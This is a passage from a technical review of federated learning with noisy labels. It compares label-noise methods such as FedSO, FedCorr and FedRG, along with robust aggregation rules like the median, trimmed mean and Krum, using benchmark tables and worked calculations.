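| FedAvg | 72.8% | 40.7% |
| FedNoRo | 66.9% | 42.5% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8% | 54.6% |
| FedRG | 83.7% | 64.6% |
| FedSO (their own method) | 87.8% | 68.0% |

Symmetric cross-entropy did well for such a simple change. Peng's version multiplies the usual gradient by about $0.1 + 9.2\,p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label. A label with a very low $p$ therefore has little influence, whereas under ordinary cross-entropy it would have the most.

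FedRG and FedSO also benefit from starting with a network already trained on the clients' images without labels. INCV, an older method that screens labels using models trained on other data, improved its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 72.9% to 86.2% when it started from the same network as FedSO. That reduced FedSO's lead over the best competitor from 4.1 points to 1.6. Symmetric cross-entropy hardly benefited from this pretraining, reaching 82.1%.

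On the news texts, no noise-handling method had a clear advantage. At noise rates up to 80%, FedProx, a general method that keeps local models close to the shared one, beat all of them with 61.8%. Small differences in these results are unreliable. FedNoRo's scores are about 2 points lower in the MaskedOptim paper than in Jiang's benchmark in all four noise settings, although most other methods have identical scores in both. That difference changes whether FedNoRo or MaskedOptim ranks higher.

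## Why is uneven noise harder to detect and correct?

Most methods for handling noisy labels were developed for training on a single machine, where one setting can suit the whole dataset. Three common methods discard a fixed share of the labels, keep only examples with low losses, or correct the loss with one transition matrix. When noise differs between clients, a setting that fits the average noise can be wrong for every client.

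### Discarding a fixed share of the labels

The simplest method ranks each client's labels by how suspicious they look and discards the most suspicious, for example the top 20%. Suppose three clients hold 1,000 labels each. Two have no wrong labels and the third has 600, so 20% of all labels are wrong and a 20% discard rate seems right. The table shows the result even with a perfect ranking, which places every wrong label ahead of every correct one (own calculation).

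| Clients | Wrong labels discarded | Correct labels discarded | Noise rate among the labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clean client | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Client with 60% noise | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| All three together | 200 | 400 | 16.7% |
| For comparison: three clients with 20% noise each | 600 | 0 | 0% |

The tool removes every wrong label when noise is even, but when noise is uneven it discards 400 correct labels and lowers the noise rate only from 20% to 16.7%. Raising the removal rate to the 60% needed for the noisy client doesn't help, because it would discard 600 correct labels from each clean client. The server could instead discard the 600 most suspicious labels across all clients, but this works only if suspicion scores are comparable between clients.

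### Keeping the labels with low losses

Detection methods usually flag examples with a high loss. A model that has learned the general pattern but hasn't memorized individual labels gives a wrong label a low probability, so its loss is high. Many methods fit two bell curves to a client's losses and treat the examples under the curve with the higher average loss as mislabeled. This lets the flagged share vary from client to client, but it assumes that every client has both correct and incorrect labels.

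The method splits a clean client's losses into two groups even though they form only one, so it flags correct labels there, as Li, Li and colleagues point out in *FedDiv* (2024). They instead have each client send the means, variances and sizes of its two curves to the server, which averages them into one filter for all clients. Suppose a clean client's curves have means of 0.1 and 0.5, and a noisy client's have means of 0.3 and 3.0. If all the curves are equally wide and tall, the clean client's own filter flags every loss above 0.3, while the averaged filter flags only losses above about 1 (own calculation).

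Averaging the filters doesn't help when loss is a poor guide to whether a label is correct. Correct labels in a client's rare classes can have high losses, and wrong labels that the model has memorized have low losses. In Peng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with synthetic noise, for example, models trained with FedAvg reproduced 59% of the wrong labels in their training data.

### Correcting the loss with one transition matrix

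Loss correction keeps all the labels. The client multiplies the model's class probabilities by a transition matrix, which converts a prediction of the true class into a prediction of the label the client would assign. Training then compares the converted prediction with the recorded label. If the matrix is right, a model that always recognizes the true class has the lowest expected loss.

A single noise transition matrix for all clients averages their noise patterns and may not resemble any one client's. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Peng and colleagues, nine of the 20 clients use only one wrong label for each class, but that label differs between clients, so the pooled matrix resembles symmetric noise.

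Suppose a client labels 60% of its dog photos "dog" and 40% "wolf", and corrects its loss with a symmetric matrix for ten classes and a 40% noise rate. The best-fitting model then gives a dog photo a 62% probability of being a dog and 38% of being a wolf. The probabilities would be 60% and 40% without correction, and 100% and 0% with the client's own noise matrix (own calculation).

The average matrix would be correct for pooled IID data, because the pooled labels follow it. It fails in federated training because each client fits its own labels for several epochs before the server averages the models. It also doesn't give the chance that a particular label is wrong, because that depends on who assigned the label.

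### Judging a label by the client that wrote it

FedSO, short for "federated second opinion", is the method that Peng and colleagues developed for this problem. It estimates how far to trust each label in four steps:

1. FedAvg trains two models, called teachers, each on a different half of every client's data. Every label then has a prediction from a teacher that never trained on it.
2. Each client estimates its own class mix and transition matrix. It starts from a rough matrix, works out the probable true class of each image from the teacher's prediction and the label, counts how often each class received each label, and repeats until the estimates settle.
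3. Bayes' rule combines the prediction with these estimates into a trust value, the probability that the label is correct.
4. FedAvg trains the final model on all the original labels, each weighted by its trust.

For an image that client $k$ labeled $j$, the trust is

$$w = \frac{L(j)\,\pi_k(j)\,T_k(j,j)}{\sum_c L(c)\,\pi_k(c)\,T_k(c,j)}, \qquad L(c) = \frac{q(c)}{m(c)}$$

Here $q(c)$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$, and $m(c)$ is the average of $q(c)$ over the data. Dividing by $m(c)$ removes the teacher's general preference for common classes, and $\pi_k(c)$ replaces it with the client's own class mix.

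In a 100-class example, an image is labeled "leopard", but the teacher gives "leopard" a probability of 5% and "tiger" the other 95%. Every client has the same class mix and mislabels 40% of its images, so the formula needs only the teacher's probabilities and the transition matrix.

| What the client does with mislabeled tigers | Chance that it labels a tiger "leopard" | Trust in the label "leopard" |
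|---|---|---|
| Spreads them over all 99 other classes | 0.4% | $\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.004} = 0.89$ |
| Labels them all "leopard" | 40% | $\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.4} = 0.07$ |
| Labels them all "lion" | 0% | 1 |

The first client rarely labels a tiger "leopard", so its "leopard" label is strong evidence that outweighs the teacher's low estimate. The second client often does, so its label adds little to the teacher's 5%. A shared matrix can't separate these cases. If one of 20 clients labels its mislabeled tigers "leopard" and the other 19 spread theirs over all classes, the average matrix gives the label a trust of 0.57 at every client (own calculation), which is far too high for the one client and too low for the other 19.

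### How much the client-specific part adds

Peng and colleagues tested the components separately by changing how they weighted the labels and retraining the final model. The second and third columns show how often CIFAR-100 labels are judged wrongly with a threshold of 0.5.

| How labels get their weights | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
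|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 100% | 0% | 82.1% | 62.4% |
| Prediction of the teacher trained on the label | 25.2% | 19.4% | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| The same teacher, with Bayes' rule | 96.7% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 63.3% |
| Prediction of the other teacher | 0.1% | 70.9% | 85.8% | 61.4% |
| The other teacher, with Bayes' rule and shared estimates | 12.3% | 17.9% | 86.6% | 67.0% |
| The other teacher, with Bayes' rule and the client's own estimates (FedSO) | 8.4% | 11.7% | 87.8% | 68.0% |

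Client-specific inference raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.4% to 68.0% when the predictions came from the teacher that hadn't seen the label, but lowered it from 65.0% to 63.3% when they came from the teacher that had. Bayes' rule multiplies the teacher's odds even when memorization has inflated them. If a teacher has partly memorized a wrong label and gives it a probability of 30%, Bayes' rule would raise that to 98% for the first client in the leopard example (own calculation). Using the held-out predictions without Bayes' rule leads to rejecting most of the correct labels, especially for ambiguous images.

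Most of the increase from 61.4% to 68.0% comes from using Bayes' rule, since one set of estimates shared by all clients already reaches 67.0%. Replacing the shared estimates with each client's own adds 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

Even that difference comes mostly from class mix. Replacing only the clients' transition matrices with a shared one lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, whereas replacing only their class mixes lowered it by 1.1 and 0.8. Differences in where the errors go, which this benchmark was built to study, therefore change accuracy by less than half a point here. They matter more at clients that always confuse the same classes. At the only CIFAR-100 client where all of a class's errors go to a single wrong class, sharing the matrix moved an extra 4.6% of the total weight onto wrong labels, compared with 1.0% at the other clients.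 That client holds only a small part of the data, so the difference barely affects the final model.

Correcting labels was riskier than weighting them. When clients replaced every label whose trust was below 0.5 with the most probable class, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. Discarding those labels lowered it by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. Correcting a label requires identifying the right class, and a client's errors don't help with this when they are spread evenly across the other classes.

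### Results and limits of FedSO

FedSO beat the best of 15 other methods on all five datasets in the study, by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Its largest lead was on brain scans with synthetic noise, where its average recall over five kinds of bleeding was 49.3%, compared with 43.1% for FedRG and 26.7% for FedAvg. On the rarest kind, however, FedSO's recall was 5.2%, while the strongest competitor reached 9.6%. On CIFAR images, FedSO led three competitors by at least 2 points when Peng and colleagues divided the data among 10, 50 or 100 clients, although the smallest client held just 116 images.

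Part of the final model's accuracy comes from its loss, symmetric cross-entropy. With ordinary cross-entropy and no trust weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.6%. Changing only the loss raised it to 82.1%, and adding only the weights raised it to 84.9%.

The synthetic tests also don't cover clients with different noise rates, as in the three-client example, because every client has 40% wrong labels. FedSO might have trouble if rates differed widely, because it never lets a client's estimated matrix fall below 50% correct labels for any class. This limit keeps the estimates from swapping two classes, but it is wrong for a client with 60% noise. It may still do little harm, because 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100-N, which has labels from crowd workers, also have less than 50% correct labels, and FedSO led there by 2.8 points.

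The method assumes that each class looks the same at every client and that mistakes depend only on the class. Hospitals with different scanners would violate the first assumption, and blurred images would violate the second. If one hospital deliberately uses a different boundary between two diagnoses, the method will also count its labels as errors. The two teachers use 120 extra rounds of communication, though 40 gave the same accuracy. The networks also start from 100 rounds of pretraining without labels.

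### Sorting clients into clean and noisy

FedCorr, the 2022 method of Xu and colleagues, looks for clean clients before it looks for wrong labels. It relies on a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly a point gains neighbors as one looks farther out. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbors in a plane and eight times as many in three-dimensional space, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the distances from a point to its $n$ nearest neighbors and $r_{\max}$ is the largest of them, the estimate is

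$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

FedCorr applies this to a client's predictions. With clean labels, a trained model's predictions cluster tightly around one point per class. Wrong labels shift individual predictions toward other classes in many directions, so the predictions around each point spread into more dimensions. Each client sends the server a single number, its average score. The scores of clean and noisy clients overlap more as training goes on, so the server adds up each client's scores over several passes through all the clients before dividing the clients into two groups. Only clients in the noisy group then use their own losses to find wrong labels, which avoids flagging correct labels on the clean clients.

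This sorting works only if every client takes part in each pass of the first stage and some clients are clean. A client that joins late has a low total and can be misclassified as clean. The server always forms two groups, and FedCorr sets the estimated noise rate of the group with lower totals to zero. If all clients have 40% noise, some will still count as clean, and the later stage that trains only on clean clients will use their labels uncorrected.

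Xu and colleagues found that training one client at a time in the first stage contributed most to accuracy. Without it, accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 78.4% when 40% of the clients had noisy labels. But it also fell from 93.8% to 86.1% when all the labels were correct, so only part of the benefit is related to noise.

Kang and colleagues tested FedCorr and FedDiv with no clean clients. On each of the 50 clients, 20% of the labels were wrong, and the wrong labels came from classes similar to the true one, according to a neural network. A lower Dirichlet value means stronger class skew. The figures are percent accuracy.

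| Dataset | Dirichlet value | FedAvg | FedCorr | FedDiv | FedLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 65.6 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 36.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 39.5 |
| CINIC-10 (a larger set with the same classes) | 0.5 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 45.2 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods did far worse than plain FedAvg, and with strong skew they did no better than guessing. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the use of losses, which vary so much between clients with different classes that the filters mistake correct labels for wrong ones and change them. The decline with stronger skew fits that explanation. FedDiv also did much worse than FedAvg on CINIC-10 when the skew was strong, scoring 26.8% against 46.7% at a Dirichlet value of 0.1. But FedCorr, which also uses losses, stayed within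 2 points of FedAvg on CINIC-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of noise. Results on CIFAR-10 also varied by 10 to 19 points between runs in the two milder settings, which suggests that training sometimes failed for reasons specific to this set-up.

About 40% of the clients were clean in the original experiments on skewed CIFAR-10. FedCorr beat FedAvg by 12 to 14 points in those experiments, and Li and colleagues reported another 3 to 4 points for FedDiv. The absence of clean clients probably explains part of the reversal. *FedRG* provides some support for this explanation. With 40% noise at every client and strong skew, FedCorr scored lower than FedAvg in three of four tests on CIFAR-10.

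Kang and colleagues' method, FedLID, calculates the dimensionality score for each image instead of each client. The scores of mislabeled images fall early in training and then rise again, while those of correctly labeled images stay low. A client relabels an image when the image's score has risen unusually far above its minimum. FedLID doesn't use losses, but its lead over FedAvg in the five rows is at most 3 points and usually about 1, which is within the variation between runs for CIFAR-10.

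The second part of the method is also questionable. It is meant to give doubtful images less influence, but the published formula adds the credibility score to the loss instead of multiplying the loss by it. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the score would have no effect unless training also adjusts it.

### Comparing labels with the images

*FedRG* (2026) uses the similarity between images to look for wrong labels. The clients first train a network together without labels, teaching it to represent two altered versions of the same image alike and different images differently. Each client then groups its images into clusters and records how each label's images are distributed across the clusters. A label is suspicious if its image lies in clusters where that label is rare.

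Suppose an image belongs to cluster A with probability 0.9 and to cluster B with probability 0.1. If 80% of the images labeled "dog" are in A and 20% in B, the label "dog" scores $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If 10% of the images labeled "wolf" are in A and 90% in B, "wolf" scores 0.18 (own calculation). A correct label from a rare class can still score well, because the clusters depend only on the images.

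Each client uses its own transition matrix to correct the loss for labels that look wrong. Averaging these matrices across clients lowered performance in all four noise settings on CIFAR-10. But in two of those settings, all clients had the same noise matrix, so a shared estimate should have worked at least as well. The matrices must therefore reflect something besides noise, perhaps the clients' different class mixes.

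FedRG beat the next best method on CIFAR-10 by 4 to 10 points, but every client had 40% noise, so the test could not show how FedRG handles clean clients. It might flag their correct labels, as the loss-based filters do, because it uses two bell curves to separate suspicious labels from the rest.

### Estimating each client's noise rate

A client that knew its noise rate could at least discard the right number of labels. *FNRE* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this rate using one client that has a small set of correct labels. That client measures the shared model's accuracy, and the server sends the result to the other clients. Each of them compares the model's predictions with its own labels and uses the accuracy to infer how many labels are wrong. The estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.82% to 2.19% on image data and human activity sensor data.

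For symmetric noise that is unrelated to the model's mistakes, the inference takes one line. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and it agrees with a fraction $r$ of the client's labels, then

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{a - r}{a - \frac{1-a}{C-1}}$$

With ten classes, an accuracy of 80% and an agreement of 50%, the estimated noise rate is 39%. The estimate is wrong when the model's accuracy on the client's data differs from the announced accuracy. If a client has only correct labels but holds classes on which the model is right just 60% of the time, the formula gives a noise rate of 26%. Memorization makes the estimate too low. For a client with 40% noise, the formula detects no noise if the model reproduces 95% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones (own calculation). The estimate is therefore most reliable early in training or with a model that hasn't trained on the client's labels.

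A noise rate also doesn't show where the errors go. In Peng's benchmark, every client would get the same noise rate, 40%. A method by Lu and colleagues that looks for extremely noisy clients found none in this benchmark in any round, and it finished within 0.1 points of FedAvg on the four CIFAR datasets.

### When few clients are clean

Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*, reduced the number of clean clients step by step, using the noise scheme of Xu and colleagues on moderately skewed data with 100 clients. The table gives the best accuracy (%) in each run on CIFAR-10. We calculated the average noise rates ourselves.

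| Clean clients | Average noise rate | FedAvg | FedCorr | FedNoRo | Local K-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% | 64.1 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 79.3 |
| 15% | 46% | 62.2 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
| 15% | 57% | 53.7 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| None | 54% | 53.4 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 73.9 |
| None | 68% | 41.9 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 64.9 |

The first two rows have almost the same amount of noise, but the second has half as many clean clients. FedAvg scores 2 points lower in the second row, and FedCorr scores 7 points lower. The third and fourth rows show the same contrast. FedCorr drops 7 points and FedNoRo drops 8, although the noise rate falls slightly. Methods that look for clean clients therefore handle noise concentrated at some clients more easily than noise that reaches all of them. In the last row, where every client has a nominal noise level of at least 50%, FedCorr's advantage over FedAvg shrinks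 from 16 points to 6.

The other datasets don't confirm the pattern. On CIFAR-100, FedCorr scored about the same in the first two rows and 2 points higher in the fourth than in the third. On a set of bone X-rays, it scored 12 points lower in the fourth row than in the third, but so did FedAvg.

Local K-similarity needs no clean clients because each client protects its own training. Every client receives a network that someone has already trained on other images without labels. For each image in a batch of 50, this network finds the four most similar ones. The client then adds a second term to its loss that rewards its own model for representing these images alike:

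$$L_{\text{sim}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in N} \exp(\langle z, z_i\rangle / s)}{\sum_{l} \exp(\langle z, z_l\rangle / s)}$$

Here $z$ is the model's representation of the image, $N$ contains its four neighbors, the lower sum runs over the batch, and $s$ is a constant that Amgain and colleagues set to 0.3. To memorize a wrong label, the model has to separate an image from others that look like it, and this term penalizes that separation. The term has three times the weight of the ordinary loss.

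This method has an advantage in the table's comparison because its network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the other methods started from random parameters. In a separate test with 30% clean clients and a larger network, Amgain and colleagues started FedAvg from the pretrained parameters without adding the similarity term. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.4% to 75.4%, more than the 72.8% that the similarity term achieved from a random start. On tissue images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, the similarity term alone did better than pretraining alone, with 93.0% against 90.7%. Using both gave the highest accuracy on each dataset, 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on the tissue images.

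## Does robust aggregation protect the shared model?

Most methods in the previous section have clients judge their own labels. Robust aggregation changes only the last step of a round, when the server combines the clients' updates. The server uses a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates instead of averaging them all.

### Four alternatives to the average

Suppose five equally large clients send changes of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 8.0 for one parameter, and the last client is faulty. The other four changes average 1.28. The table shows the result the server would get from each aggregation rule (own calculation).

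| Rule | How it combines the updates | Result | Result if the faulty client sends 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds them up and divides by five | 2.62 | 161 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, averages the rest | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbors | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 1.3 | 1.3 |

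The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum and the geometric median treat a client's whole update as one point with one coordinate per parameter. For each update, Krum adds up the distances to its nearest neighbors (two in this example). It keeps the update with the smallest sum, so the new shared model is one client's model. The geometric median equals the ordinary median when there is a single parameter, but the two usually differ when there are many.

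### What the rules were built for

These rules come from research on Byzantine failures, in which a minority of clients send arbitrary updates because of an attack or a malfunction. The server tries to approximate the average of the honest updates without knowing which clients are faulty. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a standard definition of robustness that allows a rule's error to grow with the differences among the honest updates. The server can identify the correct update by majority if all honest clients send the same one, but if their data differ, an honest client can look like a faulty one. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the standard rules rely heavily on honest clients having similar data.

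Suppose all labels are correct, but only one of five clients has photos of wolves. For a parameter that raises the score for "wolf", that client sends a change of +2.0 and the other four each send −0.1. The average is +0.32, so the shared model gets better at recognizing wolves. All four robust rules give −0.1, which makes the model worse at recognizing them (own calculation).

Robust rules can reduce accuracy when there is nothing to defend against. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 honest clients and strong class skew, and robust rules did noticeably worse than averaging. Smoothing each client's gradients over several rounds removed most of the error caused by small batches but not the error caused by differences between clients' data, which they proved is unavoidable in the worst case. They also tested label flipping at 4 of the 17 clients, but compared the rules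 only with an average over the honest clients, so the results can't show whether the rules beat a plain average that includes the mislabeled data.

### How a mislabeling client differs from an attacker

A client with wrong labels still trains as instructed and sends the result, so it cannot send an arbitrary update. For any single image, the vector $p - y$ that drives the gradient is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$, whatever the label. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, for some data, arbitrary updates widen the gap between training and test performance more than the worst possible data corruption does. In experiments on MNIST, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) found that robust rules performed about equally well under label flipping but very differently under one attack that manipulates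 updates directly.

There may also be no majority of clients with clean labels. When noise rates rise linearly across clients, every client but the first has some wrong labels, and the average of the honest clients' updates is no longer a meaningful target. A robust rule can then only pull the result toward the typical client. If most clients label huskies as wolves, the median keeps the mistake and discards the updates of the few clients that label huskies correctly.

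### When the plain average has the smaller error

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analyzed clients whose only fault is wrong labels. (They are not the team behind FedSO.) A fraction $\delta$ of the clients is "poisoned", meaning that any share of their labels may be wrong, and the rest are "regular". In each round, every client sends one gradient, smoothed over earlier rounds, so the analysis leaves out the drift that several local epochs cause. It rests on two distances:

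$$\max_{k\ \text{regular}} \lVert \nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert \le \xi, \qquad \max_{k\ \text{poisoned}} \lVert \nabla \tilde f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert \le A$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the average gradient of the regular clients, $\xi$ is the maximum distance of any regular client's gradient from that average, and $A$ is the maximum distance for any poisoned client's gradient.

If $\tilde g$ is the average gradient of the poisoned clients, a plain average over all clients gives

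$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla f + \delta\,\tilde g = \nabla f + \delta\,(\tilde g - \nabla f)$$

The average is therefore off by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule is off by at most $\rho\,\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule. When up to a third of clients are poisoned, no rule can have $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, because the server can't tell which clients those are.

These errors set a limit on how closely training can approach a minimum of the regular clients' loss. The theorems express the limit as the average squared length of $\nabla f$ that remains after many rounds:

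| Result | Applies to | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 7 | Robust rules | at most of order $\rho^2 \xi^2$ |
| Theorem 8 | Plain average | at most of order $\delta^2 A^2$ |
| Theorem 9 | Any method that treats clients interchangeably | in the worst case, at least of order $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$ |

Theorems 7 and 8 have the same hidden constants, so the plain average has a smaller bound than a robust rule when $\delta A < \rho\,\xi$. Even if the rule has the smallest possible $\rho$, the plain average has the smaller bound when $A$ is below $1.25\,\xi$ with one poisoned client in ten, or below $2.5\,\xi$ with three in ten (own calculation).

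With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero, so robust rules have almost no remaining error while the plain average still has some. Class skew increases $\xi$, but wrong labels can increase $A$ only up to a point. For softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, Peng, Li and colleagues prove the same kind of upper limit for both distances. They also prove that $\xi$ is of the same order as this limit when each regular client holds a class of its own. With nine regular clients and ten classes, their inequalities allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$ (own calculation), so the proof alone doesn't establish that averaging does better. But in their measurements, the two distances were close when each client held one class, for both softmax regression and neural networks.

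The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its theorems support. When few clients are poisoned and data differ strongly between clients, the bounds for the trimmed mean and the plain average are of the same order. With one poisoned client in ten, they differ by a factor of 1.6 if constants are ignored (own calculation). Both are upper bounds, and a higher one doesn't prove that a rule performs worse.

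### One mislabeled client in ten

The experiments used ten clients, one of which relabeled digit $b$ as $9-b$ or as the class to which the shared model assigned the lowest probability. For softmax regression on IID MNIST, robust rules stayed close to the accuracy reached without wrong labels, and the plain average did clearly worse. When each client held one class, the plain average did best, both on MNIST and with a small network on CIFAR-10. It still generally did best in this one-class setting when two or three clients were mislabeled.

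The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, for a small network on MNIST from a set of runs that varied both the class skew and the share of labels the bad client flipped. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average. LFighter groups clients by their output-layer gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| Dirichlet value | Labels flipped at the bad client | Average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
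|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (nearly IID) | 0% | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 5 (nearly IID) | 100% | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 (extreme skew) | 0% | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 (extreme skew) | 100% | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

Under extreme skew, the plain average beat the trimmed mean by 14.5 points when no labels were wrong and by 12.5 points when the bad client flipped all its labels. With all those labels flipped, the plain average lost 9.5 points and the trimmed mean lost 7.5. So the plain average led because the trimmed mean discards useful updates from regular clients, not because averaging resisted wrong labels better.

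At a Dirichlet value of 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by 11 points when all of the bad client's labels were wrong. When 60% were wrong, FABA did worse than averaging, probably because the bad client no longer stood out from regular clients with unusual classes. Removing outliers may therefore help least at the intermediate noise rates that most clients have in practice.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, studies networks without a server, where each client combines its own model with only its neighbors' models. One poisoned client out of ten can then supply a third of the models that a neighbor combines. With strongly skewed data, the error of robust rules depends on the highest share of poisoned clients in any neighborhood, while the error of the plain average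 depends on their share overall. A similar problem arises with a server when only some clients take part in each round. Even if only 20% of all clients are bad, some rounds will by chance include more than the 30% that a robust rule is set to handle.

### Robust rules when noise rates rise gradually

Jiang and colleagues tested all four rules in their benchmark, with noise rates that increase linearly across clients. For the trimmed mean and Krum, which need an estimate of the share of bad clients, they set that estimate to 30%. The table gives F1 scores in percent under symmetric noise.

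| Data and split | Noise rates | FedAvg | Geometric median | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 40% | 73.4 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 63.3 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 80% | 54.2 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 43.1 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 shards | 0 to 40% | 60.1 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 49.2 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 shards | 0 to 80% | 38.7 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 30.9 | 15.3 |
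| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 80% | 27.2 | 26.3 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 shards | 0 to 40% | 32.3 | 33.0 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 1.5 |
| AGNews, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0 to 80% | 58.8 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

The trimmed mean and Krum did not beat FedAvg in any of the 28 settings with synthetic noise, which included pair-flip and mixed noise. The geometric median beat FedAvg in 15 of them, mostly by less than 3 points. The median beat it in 8, but in none of the 12 settings on CIFAR-100.

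Jiang and colleagues point out that Krum does badly because it discards nine of the ten models in every round. With skewed data, the model it keeps is also much more accurate on some classes than others. The median's failure on CIFAR-100 resembles the wolf example. With 20 shards per client, only about two of the ten clients in a round hold any given class, compared with about four on CIFAR-10 with five shards (own calculation). A change that only two of ten clients make to a parameter rarely affects the median.

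The trimmed mean's low scores on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain. Because it averages the middle values, we would expect it to score between the plain average and the median, as it did in 11 of 12 settings on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it scored below both in 11 of 12 settings. An implementation detail may be responsible.

The benchmark also includes IID data with crowd workers' labels, where all clients have about the same noise rate. FedAvg scored 88.4%, the geometric median 88.2%, the median 85.9%, the trimmed mean 85.8% and Krum 75.6%. A robust rule has little to remove in this setting and mainly loses information.

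### Why the trimmed mean did well in an earlier study

In the experiments of Tam and colleagues, the trimmed mean reached 73.1% on IID CIFAR-10 when about a fifth of the clients had only wrong labels, compared with 58.2% for FedAvg. The way noise is divided among clients can explain much of the contrast with Jiang's results. Suppose that the data are IID, all clients have the same pattern of mistakes and each takes one gradient step. Client $k$'s expected gradient is then

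$$g_k = g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon_k\,(g_{\text{wrong}} - g_{\text{clean}})$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient with correct labels and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ the gradient when every label is wrong. For each parameter, sorting the clients by their gradients also sorts them by noise rate. The median therefore gives the gradient of a client with the median noise rate, and the trimmed mean gives that of a client with the trimmed mean of the rates. The next table compares these rates, assuming that the trimmed mean drops 30% of the clients at each end (own calculation).

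| Clients' noise rates | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Linear ramp, 0 to 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Truncated Gaussian, center 0.3, width 0.4 | 42% | 39% | 40% |
| 20% of clients wholly mislabeled | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% of clients wholly mislabeled | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 60% of clients wholly mislabeled | 60% | 100% | 75% |

A robust aggregation rule can remove nearly all the label noise if only a minority of clients have it. If noise rates rise linearly from the cleanest client to the noisiest, the rule removes none, because dropping the cleanest clients cancels the benefit of dropping the noisiest. Uneven noise is therefore easier to defend against than even noise only if most clients are fairly clean.

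Tam's results on CIFAR-10 mostly follow this pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Split | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wholly mislabeled | IID | 58.2 | 73.1 | +14.9 |
| 30% wholly mislabeled | IID | 51.2 | 64.9 | +13.7 |
| 40% wholly mislabeled | IID | 42.8 | 41.9 | −1.0 |
| Graded, average 42% | IID | 57.0 | 60.8 | +3.8 |
| Graded, average 46.5% | IID | 51.2 | 54.3 | +3.1 |
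| 30% wholly mislabeled | Class skew | 53.5 | 60.9 | +7.4 |
| Graded, average 46.5% | Class skew | 52.8 | 52.3 | −0.6 |

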